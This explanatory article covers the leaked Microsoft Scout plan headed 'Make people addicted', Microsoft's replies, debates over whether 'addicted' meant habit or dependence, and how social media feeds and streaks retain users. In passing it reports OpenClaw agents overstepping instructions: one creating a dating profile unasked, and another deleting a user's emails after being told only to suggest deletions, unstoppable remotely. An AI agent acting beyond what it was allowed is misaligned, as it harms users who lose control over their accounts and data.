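# Engagement-maximizing design and the Microsoft Scout leak

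## What the leaked Scout documents said and how Microsoft responded

Engagement-maximizing design means designing a product to raise its measured use, whether or not the added use serves the user. Critics have mostly directed this charge at social media and companion chatbots. In June 2026 it spread to office software when 404 Media published *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant*, by Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg. They had seen an internal plan for Scout, a work assistant that Microsoft announced the same day. The plan's first phase was headed "Make people addicted". Two days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to engineers that this was a "non goal".

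The dispute involves two common software measures, engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in visits, messages, minutes or tasks, whichever the company counts. Retention is the share of users who are still using the product after a given time. If 1,000 people open an app in March and 600 of them still use it a month later, its one-month retention is 60 per cent. Neither measure shows why people came back, so a tool that saves its users an hour a day may score the same as one they struggle to stop using.

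### From OpenClaw to Scout

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a calendar or a web browser, so it can carry out tasks that take several steps. To set up a meeting, it can check when everyone is free, move conflicting events and send the invitation. An always-on agent also runs in the background and starts work without a prompt for each task.

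Scout runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program for building agents of this kind. Peter Steinberger developed OpenClaw, which came out in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He has since joined OpenAI, as GeekWire noted in an early article on Microsoft's project. The United Nations University (UNU) explains that one OpenClaw process, the Gateway, runs continuously and passes messages between the user's chat apps, the tools the agent may use and an outside language model. Every 30 minutes by default, the agent reads a checklist in a file, so it can start a job without a prompt from the user. UNU also retells some of the stories that made OpenClaw famous. In one, an agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner was asleep. In another, an agent set up a dating profile for its owner without being asked and began screening matches.

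That freedom also worries security staff. GeekWire reported that Nadella had compared OpenClaw to "a virus" a few months before Microsoft adopted it. Microsoft's Defender security team advised people to treat it as untrusted code and keep it off ordinary work computers.

Two Microsoft employees came to the idea separately. Omar Shahine, who had earlier run Microsoft Word, used OpenClaw at home to build an assistant called Lobster to manage travel plans and family reminders. He showed it to an internal AI group on 26 February 2026, and by 31 March he had a new job bringing OpenClaw and personal agents to Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Outlook, Teams and Word. Meanwhile, Jakob Werner was building a desktop app inspired by OpenClaw that anyone at the company could install. Microsoft says thousands of employees downloaded it within a couple of weeks. The app was called ClawPilot, the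 larger effort became Project Lobster, and Werner joined the small team Shahine was putting together.

404 Media dates the internal pilot of ClawPilot to March. Most of its growth seems to have come later. GeekWire reported more than 3,000 daily users inside Microsoft on 1 May, up from 100 the week before.

On 2 June Nadella presented Scout at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. TechRadar's *'A new category of agents'* covered his appearance. Shahine wrote Microsoft's official announcement, which described an agent with its own identity in the customer's staff directory. The agent works across email, calendar, chat and files, and can, for instance, arrange meetings across time zones or block out time before a deadline. Microsoft stressed that customers could limit what the agent can access and require a person to approve sensitive actions. 404 Media published its report that same afternoon.

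### The planning document

The document, titled "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster", listed Shahine and Werner as authors. According to a note in the document, the text was "co-created turn-by-turn with AI" and a human had verified every sentence. 404 Media calls both men executives, which fits Shahine, a corporate vice president, better than Werner, a member of technical staff at Microsoft.

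Under the subheading "ClawPilot Overall Plan", the documentation described three phases as a path "from addictive app to agentic platform". The first phase was headed "Make people addicted". 404 Media's follow-up article, *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*, gives the text under that heading. The plan was to keep shipping ClawPilot as a separate app, test the user experience, win more users and build "the skill and tool ecosystem that makes people depend on it daily". The next sentence read, "This is already happening organically."

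Koebler and Maiberg only summarize the other two phases, in which the team would connect ClawPilot to other AI tools and eventually add new features. The tone of the whole plan is hard to judge because readers of the coverage have the exact words of its most embarrassing part but almost none of the surrounding text.

Nobody outside the team can tell from the published passages whether the heading was a slogan or an instruction, but the passages do contain some clues. Most of the tasks under the heading are what any team does with an early product. The people who wrote it worked on a project called Lobster, in a group that had named itself after the heist film *Ocean's Eleven*, so their house style was not solemn. And if people were already coming to depend on the app "organically", the phase was partly a description of what the team believed it was seeing.

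But the idea appears more than once. The summary line describes an "addictive app" as the starting point of the whole plan, and the text under the heading says the team wanted people to depend on the tool every day. The team used an AI writing tool but is still responsible for the wording, since its own note says a human checked each sentence, though there is no way to tell whether that note is boilerplate. Judging by the published text, the heading was probably flippant and the aim of daily dependence serious. Nothing in the quoted passages shows that anyone on the team wanted addiction in the clinical sense, meaning use that a person cannot control and continues despite harm.

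The identity of the "people" is also less clear than the headlines suggested. ClawPilot was then a tool for Microsoft's own staff, so phase one would have applied to them first. But the tool was plainly meant for a wider public too. The leaked documents described it as an assistant for people in finance, legal work, operations and human resources who had never heard of OpenClaw and "will never open a terminal", the text window in which programmers type commands. It would manage their calendars, sort their inboxes, file expenses, prepare meetings and run recurring jobs.

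The document also claimed that more than 1,000 employees, including Nadella, were using ClawPilot in the pilot, and that it had become "one of the most requested internal tools at Microsoft" without any announcement or marketing. Shahine reported daily use with "High Retention", as well as heavy use, measured by the number of chats, queries, workflows and skills (added abilities the agent can call on).

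These claims deserve some caution. The quoted passages give no retention rate or measurement period. If the document's user count and GeekWire's measure the same thing, the figure just above 1,000 dates from the last week of April, when daily use rose from 100 to 3,000. Most of the people behind the "High Retention" would then have had the app for only days. They were also volunteers at a software company, and many of them contributed code to the project. Their behavior is weak evidence of how long an accountant who has never heard of OpenClaw would keep using the product.

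Koebler and Maiberg spoke to two Microsoft employees, granting them anonymity to discuss internal products. One, who was familiar with ClawPilot, found the language "very troubling". This employee saw addiction to chatbots and agents growing and thought it should not be part of any product's build strategy. To this employee, the document felt like "saying the quiet part out loud". The other employee seemed less concerned, suggesting that addictiveness was the end goal of all software from the major technology companies and that Microsoft was luckily rather bad at it compared with its rivals.

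The two employees disagree about how much the phrase matters, but neither dismisses it as a joke in the quoted remarks. One was alarmed by what seemed to be a strategy that somebody had carelessly written down, while the other saw it as the industry's normal aim. They are only two people in a very large company, and 404 Media does not place either on Shahine's team, so their remarks are better evidence of how the phrase sounded inside Microsoft than of what its writers intended.

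### Microsoft's replies and 404 Media's rejoinder

Before publishing, 404 Media asked Microsoft specifically about the "make people addicted" wording and requested comment and context. Microsoft replied with a link to its public announcement of Scout and answered none of the questions.

Nadella responded on Thursday 4 June in a message to staff, which the technology news site The Information obtained. *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan to make Microsoft's AI agent*, in The Decoder, cites The Information's report that the message went to about 50 top engineers. The word "publicly" in the headline is wrong, because Nadella was writing to colleagues and outsiders know of the message only because it also leaked.

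Nadella wrote that making people addicted was "absolutely a non goal" and that, if anything, Microsoft was "doing the exact opposite". He said the company wanted AI to empower people and add value to human endeavor and economic growth, and that the teams should be clear about that. He also said he did not know what the document was or "who is writing and leaking this nonsense", and that those people "may want to go work elsewhere". His message linked to a summary of the story on Futurism, not to 404 Media's own article, which named the authors.

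Nadella did not call the document a fake. In the quoted passages, he rejected its aim and expressed puzzlement about its origin. Both are compatible with 404 Media's account of it. The threat covered both writers and leakers, so it is hard to tell which had angered him more.

404 Media responded to Nadella's puzzlement by pointing out that its first article had named Shahine and Werner. It also noted that Shahine had conceived Scout, pitched it, led its development and announced it on Microsoft's official blog, and held the job title "Corporate Vice President of Microsoft Scout". The site concluded that Nadella either had not read the article or did not know what was going on with one of the company's highest-profile products.

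The objection is mocking, but it is right on the main point that the plan can't be dismissed as the work of a junior employee with no say over the product. That doesn't mean Nadella was pretending, since the chief executive of a company as big as Microsoft may use a tool and present it on stage without ever having opened its team's planning document. Nadella still disagreed with the product head's stated plan, and outsiders cannot see how the two men resolved the disagreement.

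Microsoft's spokesperson, identified by Kotaku as Frank Shaw, gave a milder response than its chief executive. He told The Information that Scout was for helping people get tasks done, "not encouraging dependency", and 404 Media quotes the rest: "Our goal isn't more screen time. It's more time back." Microsoft sent a longer version to Android Authority, which Simons (2026) published on 5 June in *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI*. In it, Microsoft adds that it follows its Responsible AI principles, is taking a thoughtful approach to the rollout and will give people "clear choice and control" over how they use the agent. Neither version mentions the document, its authors or its first phase.

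The remark about screen time answers a criticism that fits social media better than Scout. Screen time is a natural measure for a company that sells advertising beside a feed. An always-on agent works while its user does other things, so a person could spend less time with it every month and still be unable to get through a working day without it. Scout could therefore give users "more time back" and still have them "depend on it daily." When describing the pilot, Shahine counted chats, queries, workflows and skills.

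The statement does conflict with the plan on the words "not encouraging dependency", because phase one was meant to build daily dependence. Microsoft could reply that people also depend on email every day and nobody calls that a scandal. It has not made that argument in either version of the statement, though it would have been a better one than the argument about screen time.

Whether the plan changed after 4 June is unknown. No revised version has come out, and the nearest thing to a correction in the published record is Nadella's line about making sure that the teams are clear. Shahine does not seem to have lost the project after the invitation to work elsewhere, at least not quickly. In September 2026 his personal site still introduced him as the leader of the team behind Scout. The site's *Press* page lists articles, podcasts and his own posts about the agent, but has no entry on the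 leaked document.

### Release, and a new name

Press reports gave at least three versions of when customers could get Scout. Microsoft's announcement of 2 June described a private preview for a select group of customers and an "experimental release" through Frontier, the company's early-access program. To get access, an organization had to enroll in Frontier, set a policy in Intune (Microsoft's system for managing work devices) and formally opt in, and each user needed a license for GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant. Itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of Microsoft's notice to administrators, describes the same arrangement, in which enrolled customers could install the desktop version at once and Microsoft would give a date for everyone else later.

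TheStreet, a financial news site, gave a different timeline. Its article, which the Miami Herald ran as *Microsoft reveals strategy to "addict" users to new Scout AI agent*, reported that there was a waiting list, that access would begin in the last quarter of 2026, and that a public beta would not come before the middle of 2027. It credited the dates to TechCrunch. UC Today's *Microsoft Scout and the Agentic Upgrade Coming to Teams and M365* listed a wider preview in late June and general availability in October 2026. Microsoft's own pages are the better authority on the release schedule, and they promised much less. In its setup guide, Microsoft warned that preview features might never reach general release.

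On 25 September Microsoft presented a new version of its Copilot app. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, reported that its always-on agent, Autopilot, was Scout under a new name. It now ran in the cloud so that it could keep working while its user was away, and Microsoft charged for it by usage. Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, called it "a renamed and revamped version of Scout" and expected a private preview by the end of September.

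Microsoft was using the name Autopilot before anyone outside the company had read the leaked plan, which suggests that it did not drop the name Scout to escape the headlines about addiction. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 May, four days before the leak, that Microsoft was working on a single app with an agent feature known internally as Autopilot. A day later, *This is Microsoft's unreleased AI super app* (Heath, 2026) included a leaked screenshot that showed Scout inside an Autopilot tab. Microsoft's launch announcement had also used "Autopilots" as the name for the whole category of always-on agents, with Scout as the first of them. The company may still have been glad to be rid of the old name.

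The general release that UC Today had expected in October did not happen. On 17 November, Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Autopilot was beginning to roll out to Frontier customers that day, while several other parts of the new Copilot app became available to everyone. Half a year after the leak, the agent was still available only to Microsoft's staff and to companies that had signed up to try unfinished software. The published usage figures cover only the staff. None of the coverage links a specific product feature, or a change to one, to phase one of the plan or to Nadella's rebuke.

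## What commentators took the word "addicted" to mean

Microsoft's critics and its chief executive agreed that a company should not try to addict its users, but it was less clear what they meant by the word. An office worker "addicted" to a new app may only mean that it is very good, whereas a doctor would use the word for an illness. Shahine and Werner could also have meant something in between, that people would find it hard to work without the tool. How bad phase one looks depends a good deal on which sense fits the text.

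### Addiction, habit and dependence

The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, ICD-11, has no separate diagnosis for overusing an AI assistant, but gaming disorder is a close comparison. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people with this disorder have impaired control over their gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and keep playing or play more despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair an important part of life, such as family, school or work, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months.

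Phase one of the Scout plan matches almost none of this. The tasks under the heading were ordinary product work, which the team could do without anyone losing control. The word "daily" only describes how often people would use the app, and many accountants use spreadsheets every working day without being addicted to them. The pilot's "High Retention" couldn't establish addiction either, because retention doesn't measure why people came back. The pilot had also begun only in March, so nobody in it could have shown a 12-month pattern by June.

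An always-on agent is an odd thing to be addicted to. Gaming disorder is about something a person does, but the user does nothing while an agent sorts an inbox overnight. IBTimes UK's *'Saying the Quiet Part Out Loud'* quotes a promise from a separate internal briefing that ClawPilot "keeps working when you are not watching".

That doesn't make AI tools clinically harmless. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research led by the doctoral student Karen Shen, which suggests that some people do become addicted to chatbots and that the products' design may be partly to blame. People can also become absorbed in agents, at least while setting them up. In *Antrhopic's Fable 5 launched this week*, Kaul describes losing track of time and spending twelve hours getting a coding agent to work as intended. Kaul is a product manager at Microsoft, though the article doesn't mention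 Scout or the leak. Such cases show that a work agent could become a compulsion for some users, but they aren't evidence that Shahine's team was aiming for that.

Habit is a much milder idea than addiction. *Pro-environmental habits*, a review of research on green behavior, quotes the psychologist Bas Verplanken's definition of habits as "memory-based propensities to respond automatically to specific cues", which people acquire by repeating the behavior in a stable setting. People often start deliberately, for example by flossing after they brush their teeth because they want healthier gums. *Creatures of habit*, a paper on changing how health workers behave, explains that if the setting stays the same and the behavior keeps serving its purpose, the surroundings gradually replace the person's intentions as the trigger, until getting into a car is enough to make someone reach for the seat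 belt.

ClawPilot could easily have produced habits like this. An employee who opens the app each morning to see the day's meetings will, after some weeks, probably open it without deciding to. But the published text mentions no cue or routine, and it proposes building an "ecosystem" of skills and tools. A worker might have no habit of opening the app and still rely on it completely for filing expenses. People can also lose a habit without much trouble. Someone who checks a weather app every morning will be mildly annoyed if it disappears, then check the weather another way.

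Dependence fits the text best, partly because the text describes phase one as making people "depend on it daily". Skills and tools are a plausible way to do that, since a worker who stopped using the agent would have to take back each recurring job they had moved to it.

For years the American psychiatric manual used "substance dependence" as its name for addiction. Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman (2021) regard this as a damaging confusion in *Drug dependence is not addiction*. They write that nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes physically dependent on them, but about 8 per cent or fewer of patients on long-term opioid treatment for pain become addicted. They also cite a review of the records of 520 American veterans with diagnosis codes for opioid use, abuse or dependence. Only 57.7 per cent showed clear signs of opioid use disorder, and nearly a fifth had no sign of addiction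 and were taking opioids for chronic pain.

Szalavitz and colleagues add that depending on something in order to function, as some people depend on insulin, is not an illness in itself. It becomes a problem when the harm outweighs the benefit, or when stopping is very hard even though the drug no longer helps. Both conditions apply reasonably well to software. Daily dependence on Scout would be bad for a worker if the agent made harmful mistakes, or if the worker stayed with it after a better tool came along because switching was too hard. The source of the dependence is different, however. Withdrawal symptoms come from the body, while much of the difficulty of leaving a program comes from its maker's decisions, such as whether users can carry their data and skills elsewhere.

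People also often use "addicted" loosely. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood studied 1,204 American adults and concluded that heavy Instagram use is mostly habit. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson says that nearly 20 per cent of participants felt addicted, while fewer than 2.5 per cent met the criteria for being at risk of clinical addiction. If users exaggerate this much about themselves, a product team could easily do so when boasting about its app. The exaggeration may do harm, however. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), the researchers found that people who overestimate their addiction have more trouble controlling their use and feel guiltier about it.

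### An admission, an old habit of Microsoft's or a bad choice of words

Futurism, whose summary of the story Nadella linked to in his message, took the heading as a confession. Landymore's *In Leaked Document, Microsoft Plots How to Get People "Addicted" to Its AI* called it "an alarming admission", because AI companies have fought the charge that they make their models as engaging as possible, to the point of damaging users' mental health. 404 Media took it just as literally, writing earlier that the "explicit goal" of the people developing Scout was to addict its users. The best reason to read it this way is that Shahine and Werner wrote the plan for colleagues. They had no outside audience to reassure, so it is probably a better guide to what they wanted than anything from Microsoft's press office.

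Landymore worries about chatbots that flatter people and users who grow attached to them, but the published passages of the plan are about calendars, inboxes and expenses, and don't mention either. Landymore also leaves open whether the team chose the wrong word or had the wrong aim. The article opens with a joke about a copywriter in trouble and ends by calling the plan "at best tone deaf, and at worst dangerously cynical".

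Other retellings made the claim stronger. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of actual or possible harm from AI. One entry, *Microsoft's AI Assistant 'Scout' Designed to Foster User Addiction, Raising Harm Concerns* (2026), states that Microsoft "intentionally designed" Scout to make users addicted. An AI system generated that summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official view. "Intentionally designed" is too strong, because the leaked plan is evidence of what the team hoped for, and nobody has traced that hope to a feature of the product.

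John Walker, writing for Kotaku, thought the team obviously meant "addicted" as in dependent. In his view, no one was suggesting that people would sit at their desks for 18 hours a day, desperate to have Scout write one more email, so Microsoft answered the wrong charge when it said it didn't want more screen time. Walker also mocked Nadella's claim to be doing "the exact opposite", asking whether Microsoft hoped to build an AI that everyone would immediately hate.

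This reading best matches the wording of phase one. But Walker was a little unfair to say that no one had made the other charge, since Landymore had come close to it two days earlier in the article that Nadella's message linked to. If that was the version of the story going around Microsoft's headquarters, the answer about screen time was less evasive than it looks when compared with the plan itself, though it still left the dependence unexplained. Walker attributes the motive to the need to recoup enormous spending on AI, which is a claim more about business models than about the text.

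In *Microsoft wants users to be addicted to Scout, their AI personal assistant* (2026), the blogger at disassociated asked whether anyone was surprised. The blogger thinks Microsoft has always built dependency more than addiction, and that Windows users became dependent through "numerous lock-ins and lock-outs" and realized how trapped they were only when Windows 11 arrived. Lock-in means that leaving a product is so difficult or expensive that customers stay even when they would prefer something else. Microsoft's history makes the suspicion reasonable, and an "ecosystem" of skills that work only inside one company's agent would be a classic way to lock users in. But the blogger names no particular lock-in, and it is unclear from the published text whether users could take their skills with them.

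The leaked text counts against the idea that Scout is meant to tie users to Windows. A caption in Notebookcheck's *AI addiction is Microsoft's primary ClawPilot goal, leaked documents reveal* (2026) claims that Scout "is designed to bind users to Windows", but the leaked description, as IBTimes UK quotes it, calls ClawPilot "a macOS and Windows app". A company trying to tie people to Windows would be unlikely to start by offering the tool on Apple's computers. If Scout binds customers to anything, it is more likely Microsoft 365.

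TheStreet was calmer about lock-in. Its article, which the Miami Herald carried, pointed out that every company selling business software wants customers to adopt its product, and that lock-in comes with every major platform. It found the way Scout was described more unusual. In public, Shahine presented Scout as an agent that understands how work gets done and takes action, which TheStreet called the productivity framing. The plan had a dependency framing, in which the team would build the habit and then add the capabilities. TheStreet accepted that both could be true of the same product, and asked whether the people who built Scout saw reliance as a benefit for customers or for Microsoft.

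The contrast between public and private language is less clear than TheStreet suggests. The leaked documents also present the tool as a productivity aid, listing chores that ClawPilot would do for people. Shahine and Werner seem to have believed that people would depend on it because it was useful. Most makers of business software believe the same of their products, often correctly, and they still end up with customers who can't leave.

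Robert Scoble, a technology blogger who once worked at Microsoft, treated the episode as a failure of positioning. On this view, the aim may have been ordinary, but the word was a damaging choice. Much of phase one would have passed without comment under a heading such as "Make it indispensable". Rude Vulture's *Microsoft Has An Explicit Goal Of Getting You Hooked On AI*, which summarizes remarks by Koebler, reports that several employees told him they had friends or relatives who had struggled with dependency and found the wording offensive themselves. A better heading would have spared them that offense without changing the plan to make people depend on the app every day, so Scoble's reading does little to answer people who object to the plan itself.

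### Battelle's argument about advertising

John Battelle, a technology journalist who helped found *Wired*, was more interested in why everyone was talking about addiction at all. In *Should AI Be Addictive?*, Battelle (2026) observes that the language of addiction now dominates criticism of how large technology companies design their products, especially Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. He thinks complaints that an app is addictive are really about the advertising business that has funded the industry's growth for decades, because an app that sells advertisements earns more when people look at it for longer.

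Microsoft is a strange company to be at the center of the row. Battelle writes that it has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies and has been the least successful at making addictive consumer products. He nevertheless expects the accusation to spread. People already talk of children addicted to chatbots, adults addicted to AI companions and programmers addicted to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI is also building an advertising platform that he says is largely modeled on Instagram's, and he expects this to strengthen the accusation. He therefore thinks Nadella was wise to distance Microsoft from it "early, loudly, and often". He ends by urging that the business models of the social media era not dictate the products of the AI era.

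Battelle explains well why the word caused such a fuss. After a decade of argument about social media, readers knew what "addictive" implies about a technology company, and they immediately applied it to Scout. This history also helps explain why Microsoft brought up screen time in its reply.

Battelle's reading explains the plan less well. If talk of addiction stands for advertising, a product without advertisements should raise little concern, yet a company that charges for software also gains when customers depend on it. Battelle's list includes Claude Code, which programmers pay for. He doesn't consider that the incentive to make customers dependent might remain without advertisements, and phase one reads like the plan of a team that still had it. By contrast, MediaPost's *Addiction Could Become Microsoft's Hidden Ad Metric* describes how advertisers might take an interest in Scout, but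 nothing in the published passages mentions them.

### Whether habit came before safeguards

In *They Said the Quiet Part Out Loud. Again*, the blogger ppb1701 concedes that Scout looks interesting and that some people will find it useful, but objects to "engineering the dependency before you've built the guardrails". The post gives the example of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February, Yue gave an OpenClaw agent access to her inbox and told it to suggest what to delete without acting. It began deleting messages quickly, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on to kill the process.

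The leaked document gives this complaint some support. According to ppb1701, it lists security and compliance among the "things to figure out moving forward", and Notebookcheck quotes nearly the same words. Neither gives the full sentence. Rude Vulture adds that the later phases were largely technical, covering Microsoft's wider AI infrastructure and then mobile and voice, and that security came up only late in the document. That doesn't necessarily mean Microsoft planned to address security late, since most early plans list unsolved problems near the end.

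By the time Microsoft offered Scout to customers, it had worked out at least some of the security controls. By Microsoft's account, the software treats the container the agent runs in as untrusted and keeps identity, access tokens and policy outside it. A controlled layer checks every tool call and network connection. Werner describes worrying that an agent might cancel a meeting and send the user's personal information to everyone on the email chain. Customers also had to opt in. Microsoft was also contributing code to OpenClaw so that other organizations could check whether their own installations met their security rules. These are Microsoft's descriptions of its own product and no substitute for an outside test, but they make it misleading to summarize the customer release as addiction first and security later.

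The complaint is stronger for Microsoft's own staff, thousands of whom had downloaded ClawPilot. If the team was still working out security and compliance while trying to win more users, employees were relying on the tool before that work was done. The order matters, according to Zbyněk Sopuch, chief technology officer of the data security firm Safetica, because designing an agent to deepen habitual use also increases the amount of data at risk (Barry, 2026, *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus'*). He also expects that, if something went wrong, a strategy headed "make people addicted" would become evidence in any regulatory inquiry.

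Neither side of this argument mentions that the safeguards Microsoft describes all protect data and accounts, and none address dependence. A company could have every one of them in place and still have a finance department that no longer knows how to close the books without Scout. The heading was about dependence, and Microsoft offered only its general promise of "clear choice and control" on that point.

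### What would count for or against an innocent reading

No addiction researcher or labor writer seems to have published an analysis of the Scout plan, and most of the commentary came from technology journalists and bloggers within a week of the leak. Barry collected the most expert remarks for the workplace technology site Reworked. John Licato, who teaches AI at the University of South Florida, rejected the idea that "addictive" is normal product thinking. He defined addiction as "an extreme, often harmful dependence" and said no software tool should aim for it. Laura Stash, an executive at the technology firm iTech, was more worried about people coming to measure their own effectiveness through the tool, at which point, she said, "we won't be able to go back easily". Even so, she advised companies to manage their dependence on vendors deliberately, because most Microsoft customers are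 already dependent.

Nir Eyal, the best-known defender of habit-forming products and author of *Hooked*, a 2014 guide to building them, does not appear to have commented on Scout either. In an interview from before the leak, presented in Ding's *From Hooked to Indistractable*, he argues that ethical builders can use an understanding of human discomfort to make designs that leave people better off. An admirer of Eyal could defend phase one on those grounds, as long as the habit served the user. Kaul doubts that the approach suits AI tools at all, because an agent that succeeds on one run and fails on the next already rewards its user as unpredictably as a slot machine. Kaul argues that a team that rewards stickiness "will build the hook" whatever it intended, and would have teams measure whether people got what they came for and left, instead of time in the product.

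Kaul's test suggests what to look for in Microsoft's records. On the innocent reading, "addicted" was office slang for liking the app a lot, and the team wanted people to depend on it only as they depend on email. This reading would be more plausible if the team had judged the pilot by work finished or hours saved, or had dropped a feature that raised use without helping anyone. It would also be more plausible if users could easily move their skills and the agent's stored memory to a rival product. The claim that dependence was "already happening organically" supports this reading slightly, since the employees who downloaded ClawPilot had chosen to.

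The innocent reading would be harder to defend if later documents set targets for daily use but none for usefulness, or showed that the team had kept a change that brought people back more often without helping them get more done. Evidence that the team had deliberately made leaving harder would be worse. None of this has come out. The only relevant evidence so far is Shahine's list of what the pilot measured. It covers how much employees used ClawPilot, but the published passages give no figure for what they got done.

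## How social media and companion apps were built to keep people coming back

Most critics of the Scout plan had other products in mind. Battelle compared it with Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, and Landymore with chatbots that people grow attached to. Social media companies keep people coming back by arranging other people's posts so that there is always something new to look at, while companion apps do so by providing companionship through a chatbot, sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

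### Cues, rewards and streaks

Nir Eyal's book *Hooked* describes a loop of four steps. The first is a trigger, such as a notification that a friend has posted a photo of the user. The second is an action that should take as little effort as possible, such as tapping once to open the app. The third is a variable reward. The user doesn't know in advance whether the photo will be flattering or how many comments it will have. Eyal borrows this step from B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which animals pressed a lever more persistently when the food came unpredictably. The last step is investment, such as replying, posting or following a new account. This makes the app more useful next time and often sets up the next trigger, since a reply tends to bring another reply.

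Eyal argues that after enough rounds of the loop, boredom or loneliness becomes the cue, and the user opens the app without a notification. The loop is more a guide for designers than a tested theory, but most familiar social media features fit somewhere in it.

On older websites, readers who reached the bottom of a page had to click for the next one, which gave them a moment to decide whether they wanted it. Infinite scroll, which Aza Raskin designed in 2006 and has since said he regrets, removed that moment by loading new posts before the reader ran out. Autoplay does the same for video by starting the next clip automatically, so viewers keep watching unless they decide to stop.

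Notifications are cues that the company can send whenever it likes. Some alert users that a person has written to them, but others, such as suggestions to look at a stranger's post, exist only to bring users back.

Streaks keep people coming back by giving them something to lose. Snapchat counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other a picture or video, and resets the count to zero if either misses a day. A teenager with a 300-day streak has a reason to open the app even with nothing to send, and will disappoint a friend by forgetting. The language app Duolingo also counts streaks, and many of its users are glad of the push to practice. Streaks can therefore help people do what they meant to do, but can also keep them doing something they would rather stop.

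### Ranking a feed

How rewarding a feed is depends on which posts appear in it. For each post that a user might see, the platform's software predicts how likely that user is to react in various ways. The company gives each reaction a weight, and the post's score is the sum of each weight times the matching probability:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability of a reaction and w is its weight. The posts with the highest scores appear first. Suppose a company gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30, and has two posts to rank for the same user. All numbers in this example are invented.

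| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's vacation photo | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.63 |
| A stranger's angry post about parking | 5% | 8% | 2% | 0.05 + 1.20 + 0.60 = 1.85 |

The angry post scores much higher, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. Now suppose the company also gives hiding a post a weight of minus 40. If the user has a 0.1 per cent chance of hiding the photo and a 4 per cent chance of hiding the angry post, the scores fall to 0.59 and 0.25, and the photo goes first. The company has reversed the order of the same two posts for the same user by changing what it values.

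When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report of abuse minus 369. So platforms count some kinds of displeasure. But a formula like this can include only what the company can record, and it is much easier to record a reply than to find out whether someone was glad they spent the evening arguing.

### How much of the use people would rather do without

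In *Digital Addiction* (2021), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much social media use goes against people's own wishes. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and their phone's web browser.

Researchers paid a randomly chosen group to cut back on six apps for three weeks. During those weeks, the group spent 56 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group did. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still spent 19 minutes a day less. This suggests that social media is habit-forming, because otherwise their use should have returned to normal.

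The economists also let some participants, again chosen at random, set daily time limits on their own future use. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, even though nobody paid them to set limits. Allcott and colleagues took this as a sign of self-control problems, because people who can put the phone down whenever they choose have little reason to set limits.

They then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that people would use the apps 31 per cent less without these problems. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a summary for policymakers, describes this as addiction driving about a third of social media use.

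That is consistent with Anderson and Wood's finding that very few Instagram users are at risk of clinical addiction, because the two studies measured different things. Millions of people can each waste 40 minutes a day without being ill. The economists use "addiction" to mean a habit combined with imperfect self-control, which is much more common than a disorder and much less serious for each person.

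The 31 per cent figure also depends on the model, and the data come from volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, when many people had little else to do. The experiment did not test particular features by switching off infinite scroll or ranking, for example, so it cannot show how much of the unwanted use is due to design and how much to people enjoying news of their friends.

### The verdicts and documents of 2026

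On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. Jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and decided that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm, according to Huamani and Ortutay in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

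The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, whom the court identified by her initials, KGM. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*, she testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and linked her later mental health problems to long use of both. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. Her lawyers therefore concentrated on features such as autoplay, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

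The jury set damages at $6 million. *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) lists $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube for $900,000. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled with Kaley before the trial. In June the judge denied a new trial, and in July Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal.

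The sum is trivial for companies of this size, but Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) notes that the case was the first of thousands. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay far more, $375 million. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) says that case concerned Meta's failure to protect young users from child predators, so it is weak evidence about addictive design.

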